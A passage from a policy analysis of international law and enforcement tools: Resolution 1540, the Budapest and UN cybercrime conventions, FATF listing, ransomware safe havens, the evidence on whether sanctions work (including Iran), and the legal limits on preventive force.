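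A treaty could not have imposed these duties on states that declined to join. But UN members have agreed to carry out the Council's decisions, and Chapter VII of the UN Charter lets the Council issue binding orders once it finds a threat to international peace. Chatham House explains that the Council relied on a precedent from 1992, when it called the spread of these weapons such a threat. The Council had also used Chapter VII after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to order all states to make financing terrorism a crime.

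Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* notes that the resolution "was not easily adopted". In an open debate six days before the vote, India and others objected that the Council's fifteen members were making laws for every other state. The sponsors replied that a treaty would take too long, and that the resolution did not authorise force against states that failed to comply. All fifteen members then voted for it.

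Each state reports on its laws to a committee of the Council, and the committee's experts record them in a standard table. The committee can ask questions and put countries that need help in touch with those that offer it, but it cannot punish anyone. The Council first gave the committee a two-year mandate. The Council has since extended that mandate to November 2032, according to WorldECR's *Resolution 1540 renewal 'shows Security Council flexibility'* (2022).

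In 2022, the experts' tables recorded 61% of the possible measures worldwide for nuclear weapons and 58% for chemical weapons, but "only 50%" for biological weapons, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2022), the small office that serves the biological convention. These averages don't show whether the measures are spread evenly across countries or concentrated in some of them. They also count laws on paper, so a country with a good statute but no trained inspectors scores well.

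Domestic controls on biological materials probably lag behind those on nuclear and chemical materials because the biological convention has no inspectorate to demand regular declarations. The nuclear and chemical inspectorates do demand them, so governments need an office that tracks who holds what. Measuring a laboratory's stock of a pathogen proves little, because the laboratory can grow more. Many hospitals also keep dangerous cultures for diagnosis.

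The resolution can still change laws, though slowly. Malaysia passed its 2010 export control law partly to meet its duties under Resolution 1540. The 1540 Committee relies mostly on persuasion. Its chair reported that it took part in 29 outreach events in 2022, and still called full implementation "a long-term task". The resolution is also narrow. It covers drones specially designed to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, but not cyberattacks, AI models or drones that carry ordinary explosives.

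### Two cybercrime conventions

Governments have used treaties to address hacking. The Budapest Convention of 2001, drafted by the Council of Europe (a human rights organisation separate from the EU), requires its members to adopt matching offences and to help one another collect evidence. It closes the kind of gap that protected the creator of ILOVEYOU, and the Philippines joined it in 2018. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism,' 'subversion'* reports that Russia took part in the drafting but never signed. Russia later proposed its own global treaty, which became the starting point for the UN Convention against Cybercrime, opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025.

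| | Budapest Convention | UN convention |
|---|---|---|
| Offences | Illegal access, interception, damage to data or systems, hacking tools, forgery, fraud, child sexual abuse material, copyright | The same except copyright, plus grooming of children, sharing intimate images without consent, and laundering the proceeds |
| Sharing of electronic evidence | For any crime | For the convention's own offences and any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years |
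| Rights | Names the main human rights treaties and requires proportionality | Refers to human rights law in general and requires proportionality |
| Who may join | European members, others by invitation | Any state |
| Status | 82 parties in June 2026 | 96 signatories and 3 ratifications in early December 2026, not in force |

The Budapest figure comes from the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026), and the UN figures come from Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*. The UN treaty takes effect 90 days after the 40th ratification, so it will not bind anyone for some time. Britain, Australia and Canada have signed it, but the United States has not. When the treaty opened for signature, the State Department told The Record that it was still reviewing the text.

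The three states that have ratified the convention so far, Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, have not accepted identical duties. Qatar rejected the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and intimate images because it considers them contrary to Islamic law and its own legislation, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Vietnam will treat the convention as a basis for extradition only with countries that do the same.

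Efforts to speed up evidence sharing under the older treaty, the Budapest Convention, are also moving slowly. A second protocol, open for signature since 2022, would let investigators ask a foreign internet company directly for a subscriber's identity and get help faster in emergencies. By June 2026 only four states had become parties, one short of the five needed for it to take effect, and 48 others had signed but not ratified it.

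Most countries now have some law against hacking. Fewer have specific powers to preserve and seize digital evidence; 54% of states had them broadly in place by the end of 2025, according to CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws*. Without these powers, a country that has outlawed hacking can still lose the connection logs that would identify a hacker.

Some evidence suggests that the Budapest Convention reduces crime. In *Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation*, Kai-Lung Hui, Seung Hyun Kim and Qiu-Hong Wang (2017) studied attacks that flood a website with traffic, using records from 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008. These attacks fell by at least 11.8% in countries that enforced the convention. They found no such effect in countries that had entered reservations on international cooperation, which is a bad sign for a UN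 treaty whose first members are adding reservations. They also found signs that attackers moved to other targets, so the world as a whole gained less than the enforcing countries did. The data are old, and flooding a website is a much simpler crime than most that now worry governments.

Neither convention would have removed the obstacle to prosecution in the Medicare case. Article 7 of the UN convention, printed in the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025), also requires intent, and the Budapest Convention's wording is similar.

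### Does the UN text help repressive governments?

Critics of the UN convention worry most about the four-year rule. In many countries, insulting a ruler or criticising the army can bring four years in prison, which makes it a "serious crime" under the treaty. The government could then ask other members for a critic's messages. *Countries are hiding censorship in 'cybercrime' bills*, by the American free-speech group FIRE, adds that the government could ask them to keep the request secret, so the critic would never find out. Governments could also raise the sentence for a speech offence to four years so that it qualifies. ARTICLE 19 (2024), another free-expression group, says that in its experience states often use cybercrime laws to violate rights in the name of security.

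Russia had sought a treaty against extremism and subversion but, as defenders of the convention point out, the final list of offences mostly covers hacking, fraud and sexual abuse. A paragraph in Article 6 states that nothing in the convention permits the suppression of human rights, including free expression. In August 2024 Iran forced a vote on deleting that paragraph and lost by 102 to 23. The UN human rights office, OHCHR, called the paragraph an important extra layer of protection, but its request that the article also name the main treaty on civil and political rights failed. A member may refuse a request if it has good grounds to think the purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions. According to EU Monitor, the EU's case for signing is that the treaty offers a basis for cooperation with many countries with which Europe has no agreement.

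Contrary to the critics' account of the four-year rule, the Budapest Convention has no such threshold and covers electronic evidence of any crime. The two treaties differ more in who may join. Budapest's members choose which countries outside the Council of Europe to invite, but the Council's own members need no invitation, and some of them, such as Azerbaijan, have poor human rights records.

The right of refusal protects people reasonably well when a request reaches a country with independent courts. A German judge, for example, can refuse to help prosecute a Vietnamese blogger. The right does little when one repressive government asks another for help. Two such governments could cooperate without the treaty, but the treaty gives them a standard procedure, makes their cooperation look legitimate, and gives them a claim to foreign training and technology.

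Governments may also extend the convention. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) compares proposals for an additional protocol, which governments are due to discuss in January 2027. China wants to criminalise deliberately spreading false information with AI, and to hold advertising, technical and payment companies liable if they should have known that criminals were using their services. Russia's draft includes extremism, offences about historical content, and a general clause for other intentional unlawful acts that cause substantial harm through computers. The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand have urged restraint. Britain would first ask whether the convention falls short and then whether another treaty already fills the gap. The cautious governments have time, because the convention's members cannot consider a protocol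 for adoption until 60 states have joined.

### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has the strongest record of any body in getting countries to change their criminal laws, although it is not based on a treaty. The G7 governments created it in 1989 to fight money laundering. Its 40 recommendations now also cover the financing of terrorism and weapons programmes, and more than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow them.

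Officials from other countries score each country's laws in turn against every FATF recommendation, then visit and judge separately whether the system works, for example whether prosecutors win cases and seize money. A country that does badly usually has a year to improve. If it does not, FATF agrees an action plan with its government and places the country on a public "grey list" until reviewers confirm that it has completed the plan. The worst cases go on a "black list", and FATF asks its members to take countermeasures against some of them.

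Banks do most of the enforcing. They check payments from a listed country more closely or drop customers there, so trade and borrowing cost more. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6% of national output on average. The exact figure is uncertain because listed countries often have other problems that deter investors.

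Listing seems to change laws. The political scientist Julia Morse found in a 2019 study that listed countries made terrorist financing a crime sooner than others, especially where their economies depended on international finance. Listing can also lead to arrests. Pakistan went on the grey list in June 2018, and in February 2020 one of its courts jailed Hafiz Saeed for terrorist financing. India and the United States blame him for the 2008 Mumbai attacks. Pakistan had detained and released him several times before, so the timing suggests that the listing contributed. FATF removed Pakistan from the list in October 2022.

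It is much less clear whether better laws reduce crime, and after more than 30 years nobody has shown a clear fall in laundering. FATF's own review in 2022 found that countries' compliance on paper with its recommendations had risen from 36% in 2012 to 76%. Yet 97% of the 120 countries assessed had low or moderate scores for how well banks and other businesses prevented laundering. Ronald Pol, a New Zealand researcher, estimated in 2020 that the whole system takes less than 0.1% of criminals' money, while businesses spend over a hundred times as much on compliance as governments recover. Both of Pol's figures depend on guesses about the size of the criminal economy, and the amount seized does not measure how much crime the system deters.

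The lists have also had side effects. Some governments used FATF's rule on charities to justify restricting groups that criticised them, and opponents of the UN cybercrime convention fear it will be misused in a similar way. Politics also limits who gets listed. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but turned down Ukrainian requests to put Russia on the black list. The black list has not reformed North Korea, which has little lawful banking left to restrict.

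A similar body for biology would need a standard that reviewers could score, and the 1540 tables are a rough start. It would also need a market that reacted to bad scores. DNA suppliers and makers of laboratory equipment could demand more paperwork from customers in a listed country, though that would delay honest hospitals too. For AI, chip suppliers could take the role of the banks. Countries that tolerate evasion already risk tighter licensing under the American rule of November 2026, but under that rule one government writes the standard, judges the others and imposes the penalty.

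### Safe havens and ransomware

A government with a bad score may be unable to police its territory, or unwilling to. The difference is easy to see with ransomware groups, which lock a victim's files and demand payment, because members of one group, REvil, faced police in several countries.

In October 2021 Polish officers at the border arrested Yaroslav Vasinskyi, a Ukrainian who had carried out REvil attacks. Poland extradited him to the United States, where a court sentenced him to more than 13 years in prison. Romanian police arrested two other REvil suspects in November 2021. Romania had been a notorious centre of online fraud in the 2000s, but it built up specialised police and prosecutors with American and European help. The Council of Europe now runs its worldwide cybercrime training from Bucharest.

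Russia took no visible action against REvil until January 2022, seven months after President Biden pressed President Putin over ransomware at a summit in Geneva. Its security service then raided 25 addresses in one operation and detained 14 people. The raids showed that Russia could find the group when it chose to. A few weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and its cooperation with the United States soon ended.

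A state that tolerates criminal hackers may come to use them. Many Russian-speaking groups write malware that shuts down if it finds a Russian keyboard setting, which spares people at home and gives the police less reason to act. Britain's National Crime Agency said in 2024 that Russian intelligence had assigned one group, Evil Corp, attacks and espionage against NATO countries.

An outsider can look for a few signs of whether a state is unable or unwilling to act. If the police also fail to catch people who rob local victims, they probably lack the means. If they protect local victims well, ignore detailed foreign requests, and make arrests only when relations with the foreign victim's country improve, the obstacle is political. Some countries have both a weak police force and a few protected criminals.

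### What due diligence requires

International law treats the two kinds of state differently. In October 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible without establishing who had laid the mines, because nobody could have laid them without Albania noticing, and Albania had not warned the ships. The court said that every state has a general duty not to knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights.

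Under this rule, which lawyers call due diligence, a state that knows of the harm, or should have known, must take the measures reasonably available to it. A state that takes them but fails to prevent the harm has not broken the rule. The court refused to assume that Albania knew of the mines merely because it controlled the waters. In a 2007 case about genocide in Bosnia, it said that how much a state must do depends on how much it is able to do. A poor country may therefore have met its duty if it passes on a warning and asks for help, but a rich country that does nothing about the warning has not.

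The rule is weaker online. France, Germany and Japan consider it binding on states whose territory hackers use, but Britain and the United States doubt that a binding rule for cyberspace exists yet. UN members have accepted it only as a voluntary norm. Most experts also think the rule does not require a government to monitor its networks for attackers it has no reason to suspect, so a state can avoid much of the duty by not monitoring them. Environmental law, by contrast, requires a state to assess a project before approving it if the project might seriously harm a neighbour. That seems a better model for laboratories that work on dangerous pathogens, where it may be too late to act once the first warning arrives.

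A state harmed by another state's breach has few remedies, even when the breach is clear. It can demand that the other state stop and pay compensation, or respond by withholding something it owes that state, but a court can hear the case only if both governments have accepted its jurisdiction. Whether the harmed state may use force is much disputed.

### Aid or pressure

The choice between helping and pressing a government depends on what it gains from policing. Let *b* be the benefit to the government itself, *a* the aid it receives for the work, *p* the penalty it avoids by acting, and *c* the cost. It will act when:

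*b* + *a* + *p* > *c*

Suppose a weak state would gain $4 million a year from policing its hackers properly, but the work costs $10 million. Aid of a little over $6 million is enough to make the policing worthwhile. Penalties above $6 million would give the state the same incentive, but they would not supply the investigators and might reduce the budget for them.

For a state that finds its hackers useful, *b* is negative. Suppose arresting them would cost the government $1 million and deprive it of services worth $8 million. If donors covered the $1 million, the government would still lose $8 million by making the arrests, so the penalty for refusing would have to exceed $8 million to change its decision. Donors could instead pay it more than $9 million in total, but this would reward it for having sheltered criminals and might encourage other governments to do the same.

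The Soviet biological weapons programme left behind an example of each kind. Kazakhstan inherited a plant at Stepnogorsk that could make anthrax by the tonne. It did not want the plant, and the United States paid to dismantle it. Russia also accepted American money to secure pathogens and find civilian work for weapons scientists, but it kept its main military laboratories closed.

Confusing the two kinds of state can do harm. A grey list that treats a poor government as a dishonest one deprives it of investment it needs. Aid to a government that protects its hackers may pay for interception equipment that its police then use on journalists. The UN cybercrime convention encourages such technology transfers but contains no guidance on how donors should distinguish the two kinds of state.

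## Do sanctions change what states and groups do?

A government that profits from the hackers it shelters will not give them up in return for training and equipment. Other states can try to penalise it by cutting off trade, money or travel. Sanctions have three main aims: to press a target to change its behaviour, to deny it the means to carry on, and to deter others. Biersteker and van Bergeijk point out in *How and when do sanctions work?* that one measure can serve several aims. Freezing a financier's accounts, for example, can keep his money from a terrorist group even if it does not change his mind.

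### From trade bans to the dollar

A trade ban stops some or all commerce with a country. It resembles an export control, but it targets a disliked party rather than a dangerous item.

An asset freeze applies to a named person, company or government body. When the US Treasury adds a name to its main list, American banks must block that party's property, and Americans may not do business with it. The freeze has little direct effect on a party with no money in the United States and no American customers.

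Financial sanctions reach much further. Most dollar payments between foreign banks pass through accounts at American banks, which must obey American sanctions. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion for moving dollars through the United States for Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients. Secondary sanctions go further still, penalising foreign companies for business that has no American connection. Eric Lorber, replying to Hufbauer in *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed* (2014), describes how the Treasury made European and Asian companies choose between using American financial markets and doing business in Iran.

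### Forty successes or five?

The economist Gary Hufbauer and his colleagues built the best-known database of sanctions. They scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the sanctioning country got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted a product of 9 or more as a success. A case with two scores of 3 therefore counts as a success, but a case where the country got everything it wanted (4) and sanctions made only a minor contribution (2) does not.

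By 2014 the database held 224 episodes, and Hufbauer counted about a third as successes. The rate since 1970 depends heavily on the goal:

| Goal, 1970–2014 | Episodes | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | 35 | 16 | 46% |
| Regime change or democratisation | 73 | 22 | 30% |
| Stopping a military adventure | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Weakening a military | 23 | 7 | 30% |
| Other major policy change | 20 | 8 | 40% |

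The United States acting alone succeeded in 10 of 19 episodes before 1970 but in only 11 of 54 afterwards. Sanctions also worked less often against autocracies (27%) than democracies (47%), and least often against countries already hostile to the sender (18%). Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of Hufbauer's co-authors, cautions against generalising because the cases vary widely. She notes in *Economic Sanctions and US Power* that their statistical models leave most of the variation unexplained.

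The political scientist Robert Pape thought most of these successes were not real. His paper *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) re-examined an earlier edition that claimed 40 successes in 115 cases. He credited sanctions only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand, the concession came after sanctions were threatened or imposed, and no other explanation was more credible. He concluded that force had settled 18 of the 40 cases, the target had made no meaningful concession in 8, 6 were trade disputes, and 3 were unclear. That left 5 successes, about 4% of the 115 cases.

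Some of Pape's corrections are hard to dispute. The database listed Greece's retreat from Bulgaria in 1925 as a success for sanctions, although the League of Nations had rejected sanctions and made a naval threat instead. Other corrections depend on whether sanctions must work alone to count as a success. White rule in Rhodesia ended in 1979 after 14 years of sanctions and a guerrilla war, and Pape credits the war. Elliott replied that governments usually combine sanctions with other pressure, so a test of sanctions alone misses much of their use. Pape answered in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work* (1998). His recount is strong evidence that sanctions rarely replace force, but he deliberately did not ask whether they make force or diplomacy more effective.

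One of the five cases that Pape still counts as successes for sanctions concerns nuclear weapons. In the mid-1970s, South Korea, under pressure from the United States and Canada, gave up a plan to buy a French plant for separating plutonium.

The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of more than 50 scholars and officials, judged each aim of sanctions separately. Its data cover all the targeted sanctions the UN imposed between 1991 and 2014, which the Graduate Institute in Geneva divides into 63 episodes across 23 country regimes. According to Biersteker and van Bergeijk, sanctions changed the target's behaviour 10% of the time, but constrained targets or sent an effective signal 27% of the time. Most of these episodes concerned armed conflicts, so the rates may not apply to sanctions over weapons programmes or hacking.

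### The states that never start

These studies mostly count sanctions that governments imposed, so they can miss the cases where sanctions work best. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that this selection effect has hidden the success of sanctions as a deterrent. In his account, states that would suffer badly from sanctions give up their weapons plans when threatened, or never make any. Only states that can withstand sanctions, or that care more about the weapon than about the harm from sanctions, go ahead and are sanctioned.

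Suppose 50 states want nuclear weapons. The threat of sanctions deters 40 of them from starting a programme. The other 10 start programmes and are sanctioned, and the sanctions stop one. A study of imposed sanctions alone would report a success rate of 10%, but the policy has prevented or stopped 41 of 50 possible programmes, or 82%.

Nicholas Miller of Brown University draws his evidence from a change in American policy in the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat of sanctions credible by passing laws to cut off aid to countries that acquired certain nuclear technology. He finds that sanctions since then have failed to halt programmes already under way but have deterred states from starting new ones. He reports that nearly a dozen countries began bomb programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since. The more a country depended on the United States, the more likely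 it was to abstain.

Pakistan fits the first half of the finding. The United States cut off aid in 1979, then restored it two years later because it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan, and Pakistan kept working on a nuclear bomb.

The second half is harder to prove, because nobody can observe a programme that a government decided not to start. Countries that depend on American trade often have American military protection too, so they have less need for a bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and tighter export controls also arrived in the 1970s. But Miller's account explains why dependence matters, and reviewers in an ISSF roundtable on his later book found the role of American sanctions convincing. His account also implies that sanctions will deter poorly where they are most needed, among states that have already cut ties with the country making the threat.

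### Iran before 2015

Iran had few ties with the United States left to lose by the time its enrichment programme became public in 2002. The Security Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006, but the programme continued to grow, from a few hundred centrifuges to about 19,000 by 2013.

The pressure on Iran became much heavier in 2012. The United States threatened foreign banks that handled Iran's oil payments, and the European Union stopped buying the oil. SWIFT, a financial messaging service based in Belgium, disconnected many Iranian banks under EU law. Iran's oil exports fell by about half, its currency collapsed and its economy shrank.

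Voters elected Hassan Rouhani, a comparative moderate, in June 2013, and Iran signed an interim nuclear agreement that November. The full agreement followed in July 2015. Iran accepted these limits, among others:

- It would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% used in weapons, and hold no more than 300 kg of it, for 15 years.
- It would cut its installed centrifuges to about 6,100 for 10 years.
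- It would let inspectors watch centrifuge production for 20 years and uranium mills for 25, and apply the Additional Protocol.
- If it disputed access to a suspicious site, a commission could settle the matter within 24 days.

In return, the other parties lifted most nuclear-related sanctions in January 2016. American officials estimated that Iran would need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months.

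The sanctions succeeded by Pape's first two tests, since Iran made substantial concessions after the pressure had begun. The third test is less clear. Secret talks with the United States had started in Oman before Rouhani's election, and Washington had given up its demand that Iran stop enriching altogether. Lorber also credits sabotage and cyberattacks, which slowed the nuclear programme. This sequence supports, at most, the conclusion that sanctions helped bring about a deal in which both sides gave way. The assessment also depends on when it is made. Hufbauer called the Iranian sanctions "a marginal failure" in 2014, less than a year before the deal.

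### Iran after the American withdrawal

President Trump left the agreement in May 2018, objecting that its limits would expire and that it did not cover missiles. At the time, the IAEA was still reporting that Iran kept to the main limits. The United States restored its sanctions, and Iran's oil exports fell further than they had in 2012. European governments set up a company to help their firms trade with Iran without dollars, but it completed only one known transaction.

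| Period | Pressure | Iran's programme |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2013 | UN sanctions, then oil and banking sanctions | About 19,000 centrifuges by the end |
| 2016 to May 2018 | Most nuclear sanctions lifted | Kept to the main limits |
| May 2018 to June 2025 | American sanctions restored, with little allied support | Limits kept for a year, then enrichment up to 60% |

By June 2025 Iran had about 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to Gulf News' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*. That stockpile contained roughly 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten of the IAEA's significant quantities.

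Iran stayed within the limits for a year after the withdrawal and then broke them step by step, which suggests that the withdrawal caused much of the growth, though not necessarily all of it. Iran began enriching to 60% in April 2021, while the Biden administration was negotiating a return to the deal and days after an explosion at the Natanz plant that Iran blamed on Israel. Iran might also have expanded enrichment once the limits expired. But the sequence is strong evidence against the idea that more economic pain by itself produces more concessions.

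A target also has to believe that conceding will bring relief. Let *S* be the cost of the sanctions to the target, *q* the chance that the sender lifts them and keeps them lifted, and *V* the value of what the target must give up. Conceding pays when:

*q* × *S* > *V*

If sanctions cost a country $50 billion and it values its programme at $30 billion, it should accept a deal that it thinks has an 80% chance of lasting, because the expected relief is $40 billion. If it thinks the chance is only 50%, the expected relief falls to $25 billion and it should refuse. The sender would then need to raise the cost of sanctions above $60 billion to get the same concession.

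The 2015 agreement also included a way to restore UN sanctions if Iran cheated. Any participant could report "significant non-performance" to the Security Council, and the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them off. Russia and China could normally veto new sanctions, but under this "snapback" they could only veto continued relief. France, Germany and Britain triggered the snapback in August 2025, two months after Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*.

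The UN sanctions on Iran returned automatically, but enforcement did not automatically follow. Russia and China say that the Western powers lost the right to use snapback by breaking the deal themselves. The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026) reports that a year later the sanctions committee still had no chair, and that the two countries vetoed an American attempt to extend the mandate of its expert panel.

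The sanctions also did not bring inspectors back. Iran had agreed with the IAEA earlier in September 2025 on a way to resume inspections, but it renounced the arrangement after snapback. The IAEA reported on 13 November 2026 that it could not rule out the diversion of nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Six days later the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

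Sanctions relief is still the main thing Washington can offer. Under a draft memorandum in June 2026, if Iran at least diluted its enriched uranium, sanctions would have been waived but not permanently ended, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). By late November the talks had stalled. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, asked what use an agreement would be if someone broke it two months later, according to Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*. He has an interest in seeking better terms, but his complaint is that *q* is too low.

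### Can sanctions reach a ransomware group?

Criminal groups have no oil exports to block and no voters to worry about. Biersteker and van Bergeijk think sanctions on most armed groups should aim to constrain them, because people committed to a cause will endure great hardship. Ransomware groups want money, so they should be easier to influence. They also depend on victims who are willing to pay and on exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into cash.

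Sanctions affect both states and groups. Once the US Treasury has listed a ransomware group, an American victim who pays it can be fined, even if the victim did not know who was behind the attack. Insurers and the firms that negotiate ransoms then become reluctant to help. After the Treasury listed Evil Corp in December 2019, the group hid its identity by releasing ransomware under a series of new names. By 2022 the security company Mandiant had linked it to attacks with LockBit, a program that many criminals rented. Evil Corp lost its brand and some income because of the sanctions, but it continued to operate.

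The company Chainalysis estimates ransom payments by tracing cryptocurrency. Its estimates were $983 million for 2021, $567 million for 2022 and $1.1 billion for 2023. A year later, after finding more payments, it raised the 2023 estimate to $1.25 billion and initially estimated $814 million for 2024. Western governments added new sanctions throughout this period, so sanctions alone cannot explain both the falls and the rise.

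In February 2024 British and American police seized the servers of the ransomware group LockBit, and in May the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned its alleged leader, Dmitry Khoroshev. Chainalysis found that payments to LockBit fell by about 79% in the second half of the year. Nobody can say how much of the drop came from the sanctions, because the police operation had also exposed the group's partners and embarrassed it in front of its customers.

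Victims have also become less likely to pay. Coveware, a company that negotiates with attackers, said that 85% of its cases ended in payment in early 2019 and 25% in late 2024. Better backups probably explain much of this, since they let victims recover without paying. Fear of sanctions may also have contributed to the decline.

Sanctions on the exchanges have a mixed record. The Treasury listed Garantex, an exchange that operated from Moscow, in April 2022. Garantex kept handling billions of dollars until March 2025, when police in several countries seized its website and the issuer of the digital currency Tether froze some of its funds, but a successor soon appeared. Software can be even harder to sanction. In August 2022 the Treasury listed Tornado Cash, a set of programs that hide where cryptocurrency comes from. An American appeals court ruled in November 2024 that programs nobody owns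 or can change are not property the Treasury may block, and the Treasury removed the listing four months later.

Like other sanctions on individuals, Australia's sanction on the Medibank suspect can keep him away from foreign banks and companies, but he may not need them. *Hard Targets* (Herbert and Bird, 2023) describes a wider aim of deterring criminals who have not yet been sanctioned. This is Miller's deterrent effect applied to crime, and it is just as hard to observe. A new hacker might give up hacking so that he can keep travelling and banking abroad, but that reason would not deter someone who wants to release a pathogen and does not expect to use his money afterwards.

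### Who pays?

The UN embargo on Iraq from 1990 made broad sanctions notorious for harming civilians. A 1999 survey seemed to show that child mortality had doubled in most of the country, and campaigners attributed half a million deaths to the embargo. Later surveys found no such rise, and in 2017 Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded that Saddam Hussein's government had manipulated the original data. Iraqis did suffer severe poverty, but there is no reliable estimate of how many died because of the embargo.

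The UN then turned to targeted sanctions. Fourth Freedom Forum's *Refinement and Reform in UN Sanctions* claims that none of them caused serious humanitarian harm. That claim covers only UN measures, and American financial sanctions can hurt people whom the law tries to protect. American rules exempt medicine for Iran, for example, but banks often refuse the payments because a mistake could cost them far more than they would earn. Human Rights Watch reported in 2019 that Iranian patients with a rare skin disease had lost their supply of special dressings after the European manufacturer stopped shipments.

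A 2025 study in *The Lancet Global Health* by Francisco Rodríguez, Silvio Rendón and Mark Weisbrot compared death rates in 152 countries between 1971 and 2021. It estimated that unilateral sanctions were associated with about 564,000 deaths a year, similar to the toll of armed conflict. Sanctioned countries often also have wars and bad governments, and the statistics may not fully separate the effects of these from the effects of sanctions. Even a much smaller death toll would undermine the assumption that sanctions are a humane choice.

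The leaders whom sanctions target may suffer least from them. Autocrats can shift the losses onto opponents, and the World Economic Forum's *The UN has more sanctions in place than ever* (2016) adds that some enrich themselves by controlling the black market. Hufbauer found that when the goal was ambitious, successful sanctions had cost the target country nearly ten times as much as failed ones. He therefore recommends imposing sanctions quickly and at full strength, but such sanctions are also the most likely to hurt ordinary people.

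### Does financial pressure wear out?

The apparent success against Iran encouraged American officials to use sanctions more widely, according to CNAS's *Five Key Conditions Associated with Successful Sanctions Outcomes* (2019). The US Treasury counted 912 sanctions designations in 2000 and 9,421 in 2021. Each new target has a reason to find partners who can trade without dollars. China now buys most of Iran's oil, largely through small refineries that need little from American banks. Russia and China settle most of their trade in their own currencies.

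Sanctions that rely on the dollar are weakening only slowly, because no other currency is as easy to use everywhere. They are weakening fastest against the states Washington most wants to influence, which have had the longest to prepare. If sanctions mainly deter countries that depend on the sender, as Miller argues, every programme that leads a country to manage without the dollar also makes the next threat less credible to it.

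Defenders of sanctions answer that critics compare them with an ideal policy instead of the real alternatives. The political scientist David Baldwin, whom Pape quotes, worried that a president might go to war only because advisers had misjudged what economic pressure could do. Sanctions with a one-in-three or even one-in-ten chance of success may be worth trying if the alternative is bombing.

This is a good argument for threats and for narrow sanctions with a specific demand, such as the pressure on South Korea over its plutonium plant. It is a weaker argument for broad sanctions that continue for years without a credible offer of relief. Broad sanctions of this kind can kill large numbers of people and may only postpone a war. The United States imposed sanctions on Iran in 2018 to get a better agreement. Seven years later there was no new agreement, and the United States joined Israel in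 bombing the sites that inspectors had once been able to visit.

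## When is force lawful, and does it work?

A government that cannot get a rival to give up a weapons programme through persuasion or penalties may try to destroy the programme by bombing or sabotage. Military planners call this counterproliferation. It appeals to governments when other methods have failed because it does not require the target's cooperation. International law permits it in few circumstances, and its record is mixed.

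### The Charter's ban and its exceptions

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against one another. A state may lawfully send troops or aircraft into another country if that country's government agrees, as Iraq did in 2014 when it wanted American help against Islamic State. Without consent, the state needs either permission from the Security Council or a valid claim of self-defence.

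The UN Security Council can authorise force under Chapter VII of the UN Charter if at least nine of its fifteen members agree and no permanent member vetoes it. In November 1990 it allowed states to use "all necessary means" to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. But each permanent member can veto action against itself or its allies, so the Council will not authorise a strike on an American or Chinese laboratory.

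Under Article 51 of the UN Charter, a state may defend itself without a Security Council vote "if an armed attack occurs", but it must report its actions to the Council. The force must be necessary, meaning that nothing milder would work, and proportionate to the aim of stopping the attack. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force count as an armed attack, and that supplying weapons to rebels does not. Building a dangerous weapon is not an armed attack either, even if a treaty forbids it.

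### How close must an attack be?

The best-known test for using force before an attack comes from a dispute over the steamer Caroline. In December 1837 American sympathisers were using it to supply Canadian rebels on an island in the Niagara River. British forces crossed to the American bank at night and set the steamer on fire. At least one American died. The US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Britain accepted the test and claimed to have met it.

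Some lawyers read Article 51 literally and say force is lawful only once an attack has begun. Others, including American and British government lawyers, say it is also lawful against an imminent attack. In 2004 a UN panel of former officials took the second view, but said that a state facing a more distant threat should bring its evidence to the Security Council. Few governments openly defend preventive force, which is aimed at a danger that might arise years later.

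In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed a looser test of imminence. Under it, a government weighs how probable and how large the attack would be, and whether it is likely to have a later chance to stop the attack with less harm. Britain's attorney general adopted these factors in 2017. They suit attacks with pathogens, because the target country may see no sign of an attack until people fall ill. But they also let a frightened government claim that now is its last chance to stop almost any distant threat.

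Governments do not apply the law consistently. In 1981 the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel for bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor. But few leaders objected when Israel bombed a Syrian reactor at al-Kibar in 2007, according to political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*.

### Groups on another state's territory

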